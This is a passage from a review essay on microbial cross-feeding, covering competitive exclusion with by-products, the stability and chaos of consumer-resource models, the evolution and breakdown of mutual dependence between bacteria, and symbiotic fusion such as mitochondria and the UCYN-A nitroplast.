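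Suppose species A breaks even when 2R₁ + R₂ = 4, and species B when R₁ + 2R₂ = 5. Both conditions hold only when R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 2. A third species that uses the two resources equally well would then have a total of 3 available. If it needs 3.1 to break even, it dies out. If it needs 2.9, it multiplies and changes the resource levels, so at least one of the other two no longer breaks even. It can join them at this steady state only if it needs exactly 3.

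This argument doesn't depend on where the resources come from, so R₂ could be a second sugar in the medium or a waste product of species A. Leakage affects how fast a resource builds up, which the model's second equation describes, but it doesn't change the resource levels at which a species breaks even.

Mathematical results confirm this for models with cross-feeding. *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* (Yu and Sontag, 2026) gives a new proof of the exclusion principle that covers such models. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (Faul, Richard and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the parameters are random and there are fewer resources than species, the probability that the whole community persists is zero. The second proof assumes, among other simplifications, that resource levels adjust much faster than populations do.

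The limit is even lower in large random communities. Mehta and Marsland (2021), in *Cross-feeding shapes both competition and cooperation in microbial ecosystems*, found that the number of surviving species is at most half the number of resources. This holds whether the resources come from outside or from other cells, so three hundred by-products would support no more than about 150 species.

### Loops and hierarchies

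A community with enough resources can still be unstable. Clegg and Gross (2026), in *Generalized modeling reveals stabilizing mechanisms in cross-feeding microbial communities*, studied this without choosing particular growth curves. They assumed that a community has an equilibrium and calculated whether it would return to it after a small disturbance. Of 450,000 simulated communities with 20 to 200 species and 20 to 200 resources, none with more species than resources was stable.

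This follows from the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each population or resource affects the rate of change of every other. With N species and M resources, the table has N + M rows, and the equilibrium can be stable only if no row is a combination of the others.

In Clegg and Gross's baseline case, a species' uptake and deaths respond equally to its own numbers. The two effects cancel, so the N species rows of the Jacobian matrix have nonzero entries only in the M resource columns, and at most M of these rows can be independent. The resource rows add at most M more. With three species and two resources, at most four of the five rows are independent. The mix of species can then change in some way that leaves both resource levels unchanged, and nothing pushes it back.

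If crowding, disease or viruses raise a species' death rate as it becomes more common, the baseline assumption no longer holds, the two effects don't cancel, and this argument for the limit fails. Wang and Liu's two consumers coexisted on one resource for a similar reason, because their growth also depended on their own numbers.

Clegg and Gross then compared ways of arranging the by-products. In a hierarchy, each compound breaks down only into compounds further along the chain, as when glucose becomes acetate and acetate becomes carbon dioxide. In a loop, one species turns compound X into Y and another turns Y back into X.

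Loops have little effect on stability when each cell leaks a constant fraction of what it takes up. They become destabilizing when cells leak a larger fraction as they take up more, which *E. coli* does when glucose is abundant. A small surplus of X then makes its consumers less efficient, so they release more Y. The consumers of Y then release more X, and the surplus grows. In a hierarchy, by-products move down the chain until some species uses them up or the outflow removes them. Clegg and Gross found that hierarchical communities could remain stable even when leakage rose with uptake.

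Marsland and colleagues' most diverse communities contained many loops but still reached a steady state. This is consistent with Clegg and Gross's result, because the 2019 model keeps the leaked fraction constant. But that assumption means the model may overstate how much diversity real cross-feeding can sustain, at least where cells leak a larger fraction as food becomes more plentiful.

In Clegg and Gross's model, cross-feeding supports diversity because by-products add resources, which raises the limit on the number of species. But more leakage of by-products tends to destabilise the community.

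### More species than chemicals

A community that never settles down can exceed the limit. Shimada and Kaneko (2026), in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle*, simulated 300 species that exchange 30 chemicals. Each species takes up a few of the chemicals and leaks a few others, in a randomly generated network. The results fell into four groups:

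- Some communities reached a fixed state, with no more than 30 species.
- Some cycled regularly, and the number of species again stayed at about 30 or below.
- Some fluctuated chaotically in a few dimensions, which means that a few combinations of chemicals accounted for most of the variation. These could exceed 30 species at a time, typically by up to about ten.
- Some fluctuated chaotically in many dimensions. Far more than 30 species were present at any moment, and nearly all 300 appeared at some point.

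In the last group, few or no species were present all the time. One set of species dominated for a while and then gave way to another. As the mix changed, so did the supply of leaked chemicals, and no species remained the best competitor long enough to eliminate the rest. This kind of chaos was common when each species took up moderately more chemicals than it leaked, and it did not occur when species leaked more chemicals than they took up.

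In Shimada and Kaneko's model, however, species cannot die out. No population can fall below 10⁻¹⁶, a minimum that represents a low level of migration or mutation, and a species counts as present only above about 10⁻⁸. If a population of one stands for a billion cells, the minimum is a ten-millionth of a cell, which in a sealed flask would mean extinction. The model therefore describes communities that missing species can re-enter, such as patches of soil or ocean, better than it describes an isolated culture. The results seem robust within the model, since changing the minimum from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰ made no essential difference.

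Clegg and Gross's findings are compatible with this. They analysed only equilibria, and they note that a community that leaves an unstable equilibrium may cycle or fluctuate without losing species.

### Is the exclusion principle broken?

At a steady state, the competitive exclusion principle holds once by-products are counted as resources. The three chemostat strains live on glucose, acetate and glycerol, so there are as many resources as strains. L and S have glucose and acetate, and the citrate population had two types on at least five resources. These cultures appear to have more types than resources only if one counts what the experimenter supplies and ignores what the cells add.

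Recounting the resources to include by-products invites the charge of circularity that Hardin acknowledged, but researchers can test a proposed by-product. If acetate supports one of the strains, adding acetate should make that strain more common, and Kinnersley and colleagues report that such additions shifted the strains' frequencies as expected. Großkopf and colleagues' model of metabolism also produced a glucose specialist and an acetate specialist, although the researchers did not specify in advance which foods each should prefer.

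Chaotic communities have more species than resources, even after recounting. They don't refute the competitive exclusion principle as Hardin and others stated it, because it applies to steady conditions, but they show that it can't be used to count species in a community that keeps changing. A species in such a community may also be absent for long periods and return only if migrants bring it back, so this isn't coexistence in the sense that matters for any one species.

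The number of by-products may rarely limit diversity in practice. San Roman and Wagner's models predict that *E. coli* growing on glucose can excrete 58 different compounds that could each support a second strain, yet experiments have found only acetate and glycerol in that role. Others may have gone unnoticed, since nobody has searched for them systematically. But each additional consumer gets less energy than the one before, and it survives only if the cells that release its food cannot use that food as well as it can.

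## How one-way dependence becomes mutual, and how it breaks down

A bacterium that lives on a neighbour's by-products depends on that neighbour, but the neighbour usually loses little if the bacterium dies out. Each would suffer from the other's extinction only when the dependence is mutual.

### From reliance to exchange

Giri, Yousif and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalent emergence of reciprocity among cross-feeding bacteria*, describe a four-step route to mutual dependence that Pande and Kost proposed in 2017:

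1. Prototrophs grow independently and leak some of what they make.
2. A mutant loses the ability to make one of the leaked substances and lives on the leak.
3. The donor starts to benefit from the mutant.
4. Each partner spends resources on making more of what the other needs.

The first step needs an explanation, because a cell gains nothing by feeding an unrelated cell. Gude, Pherribo and Taga (2020), in *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions*, suggest that cells overproduce amino acids as insurance against shortages. A shortage of one amino acid slows growth, and a cell can't adjust each one separately because many share precursors. It may do best to make slightly too much and pump out the surplus, which feeds auxotrophs without using any more of the producer's resources.

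A second gene loss can make the dependence mutual. In Hesse and O'Brien's sequence, two types of bacteria each make the same two leaky products. One type loses the ability to make the first product and relies on the other type for it, then the other type loses the ability to make the second. If both products are essential, neither type can grow alone. Each loss can spread simply because it saves resources, so the two types can become obligate partners without either having evolved to help the other.

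The donor may also benefit from the start, without any further mutation. Giri and colleagues tested how often this happens by pairing four auxotrophs with donors from 25 species. The auxotrophs were strains of *E. coli* and *Acinetobacter baylyi*, each unable to make one amino acid, histidine or tryptophan. The donors came from different environments, so the partners had no shared history. Within 24 hours, the auxotroph had grown in 63 of the 100 pairings. Among those, the donor grew better than it did alone in 40 per cent, worse in 25 per cent and about the same in 35 per cent. Both partners gained in roughly a quarter of the 100 pairings. These percentages count replicate cultures, and a 2 per cent difference in growth was enough to count as a gain or a loss.

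The donors' gain seems to have had little to do with the auxotrophs' dependence. Unaltered *A. baylyi*, which doesn't need amino acids from other bacteria, helped donors even more than the auxotrophs did. Giri and colleagues also gave donors the liquid in which recipients had grown, but it never improved the donors' growth. The recipients may release something that donors use up before it accumulates, but the mechanism is unknown. The experiment shows that reciprocity can arise easily between bacteria with no history of interaction, though a donor might get the same benefit from a neighbour that doesn't need its amino acids.

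### Paying for a partner's growth

Preussger, Giri and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Fitness Feedbacks Promote the Evolution of Mutualistic Cooperation*, observed the fourth step, costly provisioning. They grew two *E. coli* auxotrophs together, one unable to make tyrosine and the other unable to make tryptophan, in 12 cocultures without added amino acids. The strains barely grew at first. After 80 days (fewer than 150 generations), ten cocultures still consisted of both auxotrophs, and their density had risen sevenfold, to about that of the original prototroph.

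Both strains had begun to make more of the amino acid that their partner needed, which slowed their own growth. When grown alone and supplied with the missing amino acid, nearly all the evolved strains did worse than their ancestors. The strains that overproduced most tended to do worst, although the correlation was weak.

Such overproduction can spread if the benefit it brings back stays near the cells that overproduce. Suppose overproducing slows a cell's growth by 5 per cent, but the better-fed partner returns enough to speed growth by 10 per cent. In a well-stirred culture, every cell of the overproducer's type receives the same return, so cells that don't overproduce stay 5 per cent ahead. But if the return reaches only cells close to the overproducer, the overproducer grows about 5 per cent faster than similar cells elsewhere.

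The cultures were shaken constantly, but the cells created such neighbourhoods by sticking together. Between 68 and 97 per cent of the evolved cells lived in clusters averaging 45 micrometres across. Preussger and colleagues then mixed a few overproducers with many more of their ancestors. The overproducers spread strongly when they could touch the partner strain, but did much worse when a filter separated them from it and let only amino acids through. About 90 per cent of the ancestral cells also formed clusters when grown together, so the clusters had not evolved during the experiment. Amino acid starvation probably makes the cells sticky.

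An exchange can also expand to new substances. Luo and colleagues describe cocultures in which *Salmonella enterica* fed methionine to an *E. coli* auxotroph and lived on the waste from *E. coli*. The *Salmonella* evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine as the wild type. In related experiments, *E. coli* began to secrete galactose, a sugar it could have used itself. This increased the *Salmonella* population and so the supply of methionine. In another coculture, yeast came to use arginine from *E. coli* as its main source of nitrogen instead of the ammonium in the medium.

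### Why dependence is hard to reverse

In the other two of Preussger and colleagues' 12 cocultures, only cells that could make both amino acids remained. A strain that has lost one function can evidently regain its independence quite quickly. Recovering from the loss of several functions is much harder, because regaining just one does not free the cell from its partner.

In a hypothetical population of a billion auxotrophs, one cell in 100 million regains a given pathway each generation. If the cells lack only one pathway, about ten cells per generation stop needing the partner. If they lack two, a cell that regains one still needs the partner for the other. It also uses resources to make a nutrient the partner already supplies, which might slow its growth by 1 per cent.

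Let N be the population size, u the chance of regaining a pathway per generation, and s the growth penalty for each unneeded pathway. New half-restored cells arise at a rate u for each pathway, and selection removes a fraction s of them per generation, so their share settles at u/s, or one in a million. If n is the number of lost pathways, the average number of fully independent cells that appear per generation is:

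n × N × u × (u/s)ⁿ⁻¹

| Lost pathways | Independent cells per generation | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.00000000003 | 33 billion |

The calculation assumes that the partner supplies plenty of everything. If one substance is scarce, a cell that recovers the ability to make it gains an immediate advantage, so the population can regain independence one step at a time. Counting the substances a cell needs can also exaggerate how hard it is to regain independence. Where damage to one regulatory gene caused several needs, as probably happened in D'Souza and Kost's flasks, repairing that gene might restore several pathways. Recovery is harder when a gene has been deleted, because it can't mutate back and the cell has to find another chemical route or acquire the gene from elsewhere.

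### Genes from neighbours

Horizontal gene transfer can restore a missing function in one step, particularly when the genes for a pathway lie next to each other on the donor's DNA. It also makes multiple losses much easier to reverse. If transfer restored each pathway 100 times as often as mutation does in the example, a cell that had lost two pathways would regain its independence 10,000 times as often. The average wait would fall from 50,000 generations to five.

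A dependent cell often lives beside a source of the genes it lacks, because a partner that performs a function must have the genes for it. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which this may have mattered. Two specialist strains, each with some genes knocked out, received naphthalene and pyruvate in alternating cycles, so they cooperated in some cycles and competed in others. Cells that needed no partner evolved, potentially by regaining the missing genes through horizontal transfer, and took over. They grew better than the specialists on naphthalene. The pyruvate cycles kept both specialists at high density, which presumably gave them more opportunities to exchange genes.

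Gene transfer can also create dependence. Hesse and O'Brien point out that a new gene may let a species feed on a product that its neighbour releases. The species becomes dependent only if it later loses the ability to live on anything else. Hesse and O'Brien expect less conflict in this case than when dependence begins with a gene loss, because a species that switches to its neighbour's waste competes less for the neighbour's food, while one that has only lost a function may still compete for the same food as before.

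Gene transfer could also create new helpers, because many genes for secreted products sit on mobile DNA that passes between species. If a bacterium acquires a gene for an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic, its neighbours may be able to lose their own resistance.

### Partners that stop contributing

A mutant that takes from an exchange without contributing can spread until too few contributors are left to sustain the exchange. This can happen only when contributing reduces a cell's fitness. *Classifying Interactions in a Synthetic Bacterial Community* notes that exchanges of by-products can remain stable when releasing them doesn't reduce fitness, because a mutant that stopped releasing them would gain nothing.

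How much harm non-contributors do also depends on whether they can live without the exchange. Luo and colleagues report an experiment by van Tatenhove-Pel and colleagues in which non-contributors lost to contributors when they depended completely on the contributors, but won when they could reach just 10 per cent of the culture's full density by themselves. Complete dependence may therefore help to stabilise an exchange, because non-contributors can't survive for long without contributors nearby.

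### When one partner brings down the other

A weakness in one obligate partner limits both. Suppose one strain tolerates eight units of an antibiotic and the other only two. At three units, the second strain stops growing and no longer supplies the first, so neither can grow. In experiments by Adamowicz and colleagues, reviewed by Luo and colleagues, lower antibiotic concentrations stopped resistant bacteria when they relied on a cross-feeding partner than when they grew independently.

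Dependence can also slow adaptation. In the same group's experiments with *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, resistance to two antibiotics evolved more slowly in obligate cocultures than in monocultures. Pauli and colleagues exposed pairs of *E. coli* auxotrophs to antibiotics and found that the pairs adapted less well than independent strains, and some cocultures died out.

A partnership can fail without outside stress if one partner adapts better than the other. Ye and colleagues studied two *E. coli* auxotrophs, one that needed lysine and one that needed arginine. The lysine auxotroph could adjust its use of lysine when the supply changed, but the arginine auxotroph lacked this flexibility. The lysine auxotroph outcompeted its partner and came to dominate the culture, which then collapsed. This can happen because selection favours whichever cells are growing faster now, even if that growth eventually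 leaves them without the partner they need.

Mutual dependence sometimes breaks down because one partner evolves a way to do without the other. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues grew an *E. coli* strain that could not make methionine with another that could not make isoleucine. Under stress from either salt or p-nitrophenol, a toxic compound, new mutations gave one strain another way to make the amino acid it lacked. That strain survived, but the exchange ended and the other strain died out.

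Low density also endangers obligate pairs. In a sparse culture, the amino acids they release become too dilute to feed either partner, so the pair can die out after a population drop from which an independent strain would recover. Clusters reduce this risk by keeping the partners close together.

### Replacement by another supplier

An exchange can also suffer lasting damage when one partner can temporarily get what it needs more easily elsewhere. Luo and colleagues describe cross-feeding strains that evolved in a rich medium, where they no longer needed each other. Back in a poor medium, the strains grew less well together than before.

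The replacement may also be a rival supplier. Hammarlund, Gedeon and colleagues (2021), in *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners*, gave one *Salmonella* strain two competing *E. coli* partners. Both *E. coli* strains ate lactose and excreted acetate, which fed the *Salmonella*. The *Salmonella* released methionine, which one *E. coli* strain needed, and arginine, which the other needed. The strain that needed arginine grew slightly faster when amino acids were plentiful, at 0.680 per hour against 0.666.

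The methionine auxotroph declined from every starting frequency when the medium supplied both amino acids, even with *Salmonella* present. With *Salmonella* as the only source, each *E. coli* strain increased when rare. The methionine auxotroph rose from 0.6 per cent of the *E. coli* to about 50 per cent in one round of growth, and fell by about 21 percentage points when it started at 98.5 per cent.

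The rarer strain had an advantage because few other cells were using the amino acid it needed, while the common strain's growth was limited by how fast the slow-growing *Salmonella* made the other amino acid. In Hammarlund and colleagues' model, this protection disappeared if the *Salmonella* grew almost as fast as the *E. coli*, or if it made arginine more than four times as fast as methionine. It also disappeared if both *E. coli* strains needed the same amino acid, in which case the faster strain eliminated the slower one.

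The *Salmonella* needed acetate but could get it from either strain, so its dependence did not protect the slower supplier. The slower strain survived because it was limited by a substance its rival did not need. The team could not follow the balance for long, because some *E. coli* evolved the ability to make their own amino acids.

### The evidence that mutual dependence is rare

Mutual dependence may be easy to produce in the laboratory but rare in nature. In *Functional and ecological drivers of bacterial interactions in glacier-fed stream biofilms*, Gonzalez Mateu, Peter and colleagues (2026) cite studies of soil, plants, tree holes and animal guts in which 39 to 89 per cent of interactions were competitive. *Bacterial species rarely work together* concludes that negative interactions prevail and that mutually beneficial ones are typically rare.

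Gonzalez Mateu and colleagues expected to find more cooperation in a cold stream with few nutrients. They grew 24 strains from a Swiss stream in all 276 possible pairs and could classify the outcome in 242. In 63 per cent of these, one strain ended up with at least three quarters of the cells, which the team counted as competition. They counted the other 37 per cent as coexistence. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff, since coexistence fell to about 21 per cent with a cutoff of 65 per cent and rose to 50 per cent with a cutoff of 80. They are also a poor measure of dependence, because a strain can dominate a culture without harming the other, and two strains can coexist without helping each other.

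In a second, more direct test of help, the team grew each strain in medium that another strain had already used. Growth was worse than in fresh medium in 57 per cent of cases, about the same in 30 per cent and better in 13 per cent. Because the first strain had already eaten some of the food, the better growth probably came from something useful that it released.

Sadiq, De Reu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic interactions in multispecies biofilm combinations of bacterial isolates*, combined bacteria from food-processing plants in groups of four. Only 34 of 455 combinations produced more biofilm than the four species produced in total when grown separately. This standard was demanding because each species grown alone had as much medium as the whole mixture had to share, so four species that helped each other a little could easily have failed to meet it.

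The largest survey found many more positive effects. Jared Kehe and colleagues measured 180,408 interactions among 20 soil bacteria in 40 carbon environments, according to *Microbial Interaction is Among the Key Factors for Isolation*. *Droplet microfluidics for single-cell studies* describes the method. Researchers make one strain fluorescent at a time and put the other strains in colour-coded droplets. The droplets fuse in random pairs, and the brightness of the fluorescent strain shows how well it grows with each partner. When a strongly growing strain was paired with one that could not grow alone, it helped that strain in 85 per cent of cases. But most of the positive interactions were parasitic, meaning one strain gained while the other lost.

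Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a positive interaction. Kehe and colleagues included interactions that benefit only one species, while *Bacterial species rarely work together* uses "cooperation" only when both benefit. Low rates of cooperation are good evidence against widespread mutual dependence, but not against one-way dependence. For example, *Prochlorococcus* benefits when *Synechococcus* removes peroxide, although the two compete for nutrients.

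### Dependent species and rich media

A common objection to these surveys is that they exclude species that can't grow in pure culture. If 30 of the 100 species in a pond needed a neighbour under all conditions, such a survey would miss all 30 and find no obligate dependence. The droplet study partly avoids this problem, since a strain that grows alone on one carbon source may need a neighbour on another.

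Genomes also provide evidence about uncultured species. Gude and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that most microbes cannot make at least one amino acid, nucleobase or cofactor (a small molecule that enzymes need). But Hesse and O'Brien note that incomplete genomes and undiscovered pathways can make a species look more dependent than it is.

The other objection is that laboratory media contain too much food of too many kinds. *Carbon source diversity shapes bacterial interspecies interactions* (Ono, Tsuru and Furusawa, 2025) tested this with all 28 pairs of eight species in 32 media. The study varied the number of carbon sources from one to 16 while keeping the total amount constant, and included one medium with none. With a single carbon source, one or both species gained and neither lost in 36.4 per cent of cases, one gained at the other's expense in 13.6 per cent, and the two competed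 in 33.5 per cent. With all 16 carbon sources, every pair competed.

The reason seems to be that more species could grow alone when there were more carbon sources. When both members of a pair could grow alone, over 82 per cent of interactions were competitive, regardless of the number of carbon sources. Positive effects occurred mainly when at least one species grew poorly by itself. This supports the objection about rich media, although only one medium contained all 16 carbon sources, and the experiment changed the variety of food rather than its amount.

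Harsh conditions may have a similar effect. *A Review on the Interaction of Acetic Acid Bacteria and Microbes* describes a survey of 3,008 pairs in which mutualism was more common under high temperatures and extreme stress. Of all the pairs, 39.1 per cent were mutualistic and 13.9 per cent competitive. The starting ratio also matters. *The initial inoculation ratio regulates bacterial coculture interactions and metabolic capacity* reports that 46 per cent of interactions between *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas putida* were positive when the two started in equal numbers. When one outnumbered the other a thousand to one, 7 or 30 per cent were positive, depending on which was more common.

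Solowiej-Wedderburn, Pentz and colleagues (2025), in *Competition and cooperation*, simulated 10,000 pairs of bacteria from each of two collections of metabolic models, in many more environments than anyone could test in a laboratory. In media designed so that both species could grow, 2 per cent of pairs from one collection cooperated, and essentially none from the other did. In randomly generated media, over 99 per cent of pairs cooperated in at least one medium. Most pairs could also compete, and removing a single compound often switched them between competition and cooperation. Obligate cooperation was more common in media with fewer compounds.

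The simulations probably overstate cooperation, because they count a pair as cooperative if both species could grow faster together, whether or not real cells would release what the partner needs. They also suggest that mutual dependence is less common than one-way dependence. In most cooperative pairs, one species could not grow alone, while the other could but still benefited.

One-way dependence may therefore be common in poor environments even if obligate exchange between two particular species is rare. Gude and colleagues suggest that many microbes feed from a shared pool of nutrients that many others contribute to. A species in such a community could be unable to live alone but lose nothing if any one of its suppliers disappeared.

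## When dependent partners fuse into one organism

Some partnerships between species, such as the one that produced mitochondria, have become so close that biologists count the result as one organism. Kiers and West (2015), in *Evolving new organisms via symbiosis*, call such partnerships a major source of evolutionary innovation, partly because they let hosts use new forms of energy. Mutually dependent species could be on the way to fusing, or they could remain separate indefinitely.

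### The conditions for fusion

Fusion, after which natural selection acts on the whole rather than on each part, is what *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* calls an evolutionary transition in individuality. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for such a transition:

- Mutual dependence: organisms that could once reproduce independently can now do so only as part of the group.
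- Negligible conflict: the members' interests are so closely aligned that the group acts like a single organism.

Dependence has to be measured within a particular group, because every organism depends on others in some way. Lions need zebras and zebras need grass, but nobody would call them a single organism.

West and colleagues give examples of groups that meet both conditions, one or neither:

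| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict | One organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bee colonies | Yes | No | No |
| Social aphid colonies | No | Yes | No |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No | No |

*Melipona* bees show that dependence can exist without fusion. Queens and workers need each other to reproduce, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony.

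The bees in a colony are relatives, so a worker can pass on copies of its genes by helping the queen. Partners of different species have no such shared interest, so something other than kinship has to align their interests. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* calls transitions between relatives "fraternal" and those between unrelated partners "egalitarian". The origin of the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus and mitochondria, was egalitarian.

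### How inheritance aligns interests

If a host passes its bacteria to its offspring, bacteria that help the host reproduce also leave more descendants. Biologists call this partner-fidelity feedback. It weakens when the bacteria can also spread by infecting unrelated hosts.

Suppose a fraction v of a bacterium's new hosts inherit it and the rest catch it by infection. Helping the host raises the number of host offspring by a fraction b, but reduces spread by infection by a fraction c. Helping pays when:

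v × b > (1 − v) × c

When helping produces 10 per cent more host offspring but halves the number of infections, selection favours it only if more than 83 per cent of new hosts inherit the bacterium. If all of them do, selection favours any help that increases the number of host offspring.

This assumes that each host contains a single clone. Suppose instead that two strains start with equal shares of a host and only one helps the host. Helping raises the host's offspring by 5 per cent but slows the helpful strain's division, so its share falls to 45 per cent. The helpful strain ends up with 0.45 × 1.05, or about 0.47, of the original number of offspring, while the other gets 0.55 × 1.05, or about 0.58. The unhelpful strain spreads even though the host passes on both. West and colleagues therefore expect fusion between species to require something like inheritance of a clonal partner.

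Hosts can also reward helpful partners or punish unhelpful ones. Legumes provide more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid eliminate bacteria that don't glow. These sanctions can maintain cooperation even when a host picks up many unrelated strains from its surroundings. But West and colleagues doubt that sanctions suppress competition enough for the partners to become one organism, and say there is little formal theory about what would.

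The same reasoning applies to an animal and its gut microbes, which some biologists treat as a single unit called a holobiont. Skillings argues that most holobionts are more like communities than organisms and are not units of selection.

### Two species that passed for one

Microbiologists once took "*Methanobacillus omelianskii*" for a single species that grew on ethanol and produced methane. Bryant and colleagues (1967), in *Methanobacillus omelianskii, a symbiotic association of two species of bacteria*, separated it into two. One, which they called the S organism, ferments ethanol to acetate and hydrogen. The other cannot use ethanol, but grows on the hydrogen and makes the methane. (It belongs to the archaea, which biologists now classify separately from bacteria.)

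The S organism needs its waste removed. When Bryant and colleagues added half an atmosphere of hydrogen to the gas above the culture, it inhibited the S organism's growth. The chemistry explains this. Each ethanol molecule yields two hydrogen molecules, so at 25°C and neutral acidity the energy change, in kilojoules per mole of ethanol, is about:

ΔG = 9.6 + 2.48 × ln(h² × a/e)

Here h is the hydrogen pressure in atmospheres and a/e is the ratio of acetate to ethanol. The reaction yields energy only when ΔG is negative. If acetate and ethanol are equally concentrated, ΔG is about +6 at 0.5 atmospheres of hydrogen and falls to zero at about 0.14. At 0.0001 atmospheres it is about −36, which is enough to live on. The methane producer keeps hydrogen low by consuming it.

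When growing on ethanol, each species depends on the other, and a cheat has little to exploit because the S organism gains nothing by keeping its hydrogen. Yet the two have not fused, since each divides on its own schedule and keeps all its genes in its own cell. They seemed to reproduce together because every drop of culture that microbiologists moved to fresh medium contained both.

Such partners can also be replaceable. Another anaerobic bacterium, which lives on fatty acids such as butyrate, grew only beside a species that consumed hydrogen, but that species could be either a methane producer or a *Desulfovibrio*, a bacterium that uses hydrogen in a different way.

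### The hydrogen hypothesis

William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998 that the mitochondrion arose from a similar exchange. In their hypothesis, the host was an archaeon that lived on hydrogen, much like today's methane producers. The future mitochondrion was a bacterium that could live with or without oxygen and released hydrogen as waste. The archaeon came to depend on this hydrogen, and archaea that surrounded more of the bacterium's surface captured more of the gas. A fully enclosed bacterium could no longer reach its own food, so the partnership could last only after the host gained the ability to import food for it, using genes acquired from the bacterium.

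Present-day partnerships make parts of this plausible. In The Scientist's *Flagellar friendship*, the microbiologist McInerney thought that a bacterium and an archaeon that associate through a flagellum could be "somewhat of a remnant" of such an arrangement. Hydrogen exchange also occurs inside cells. Many ciliates (single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs) that live without oxygen contain methane-producing archaea (Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek, 2026, *Living together*). The roles are reversed there, since the archaeon is the guest. Some eukaryotes also have modified mitochondria that release hydrogen, although these could be a later adaptation to life without oxygen.

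None of this shows that hydrogen exchange came before the merger. Karnkowska and colleagues consider it beyond doubt that one cell living inside another was central to the origin of eukaryotes, but researchers still debate the order of events and the partners' identities. The mitochondrion is therefore good evidence of fusion but much weaker evidence that cross-feeding led to it.

Cells pass on their mitochondria when they divide and cannot swap them for another kind of bacterium. A mitochondrial genome encodes at most 66 proteins, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024). Genes in the nucleus encode most other mitochondrial proteins, which the cell delivers to the mitochondria. Moving a gene to the nucleus removes a possible source of conflict, because the gene no longer benefits if one mitochondrion multiplies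 faster than the rest.

Some conflict remains where the two sets of genes are passed on differently. In many plants, mitochondria pass through the seed but not the pollen. A mitochondrial gene that makes a plant male-sterile can therefore spread if the plant then produces more seed, even though its nuclear genes can no longer spread through pollen. West and colleagues accept such exceptions and require only that conflict be small enough to ignore for most traits.

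### Gene loss inside a host

In open water, selection favours gene losses that speed a cell's growth, but bacteria inside hosts can also lose useful genes by drift, because so few bacteria pass to each new host.

How much this matters depends on population size. In a standard approximation for asexual populations, a loss that reduces growth by a fraction s takes over less often than a harmless loss, by the factor:

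x/(eˣ − 1), where x = 2 × N × s

Suppose that losing a gene slows growth by 0.1 per cent. If the effective population size, N, is 100, the loss spreads through the whole population about 90 per cent as often as a harmless loss would. If N is 10,000, it does so only about one 24-millionth as often.

Some of the genes are useless because the host steadily supplies nutrients. Sørensen and colleagues attribute the shrinking genomes of inherited bacteria to this stable environment, genetic drift and long periods of time. The smallest of these genomes have 200 or fewer protein-coding genes. *Nardonella*, a bacterium inside weevils, has about 200 and seems to have kept only one function that helps its host, making the tyrosine that weevils need to harden their shells. It has even lost the gene for the last step of making tyrosine, which the weevil's own enzymes appear to perform.

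Once the host performs a function for the bacterium, selection no longer preserves the bacterium's own gene for it, and the bacterium goes on to lose more genes. The host meanwhile comes to rely on a deteriorating partner. The genes it uses to replace the lost ones can come from other bacteria. Pea aphids have 12 genes from various bacteria other than *Buchnera*, seven of them highly active in the cells that house *Buchnera*, but no working genes from *Buchnera*.

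In open water, helpers and beneficiaries can coexist because losing a gene to save resources stops being beneficial when help runs short, but genetic drift can remove genes even when their loss is harmful. A bacterium confined to its host also has few neighbours from which to reacquire a gene. Its partner may have to compensate for the losses, find a substitute or die out with it.

### A nitrogen-fixing organelle

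In 1998 the marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing bacterium in Pacific seawater. The bacterium, UCYN-A, turned out to live inside the single-celled alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. It gives the alga fixed nitrogen and receives carbon compounds in return. It has lost the genes for fixing carbon and for the oxygen-producing part of photosynthesis.

Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, concluded that UCYN-A, once a separate organism, is now an organelle, which they named the nitroplast. Their main evidence came from X-ray images and protein analysis. Images of cells at different stages showed that UCYN-A divides in coordination with the alga's other organelles, so each daughter cell receives one. The protein analysis showed that UCYN-A imports many proteins encoded by the alga's genes. Sørensen and colleagues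 put the number at more than 350, and the Advanced Light Source, the X-ray facility where the team made the images, says that the alga makes about half of the proteins UCYN-A needs.

In Science News, Buehler quotes the molecular biologist Oliver Caspari, who called protein import "really the smoking gun". About 62 per cent of the imported proteins have an extra section at one end that probably directs them to UCYN-A. Some of the imported proteins perform functions that UCYN-A has lost. One is an enzyme that bacteria use to start making proteins, so UCYN-A could hardly grow without the alga.

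Having only one UCYN-A per cell also limits conflict, since there are no rival strains in the same host. Unlike with mitochondria, nobody has found genes that moved from UCYN-A to the host's nucleus, so the alga must have replaced the functions UCYN-A lost with genes from other sources, including its own genome.

The strongest evidence against complete fusion predates the 2024 claim. Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues (2021), in *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont*, grew three strains of the alga. One lost UCYN-A in culture and continued to grow. Another had none when the experiments began but may have lost it earlier. The third kept it for about a year, so loss may be fairly rare.

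The algal strain that lost UCYN-A still seems to need other organisms to supply its ammonia. Suzuki and colleagues found no sign that it expressed the genes needed to use nitrate, urea and most other nitrogen compounds, although it had many transporters for ammonia. They added no ammonia to the medium, so they suspect that bacteria living in the culture supplied it. Some relatives of those bacteria can fix nitrogen.

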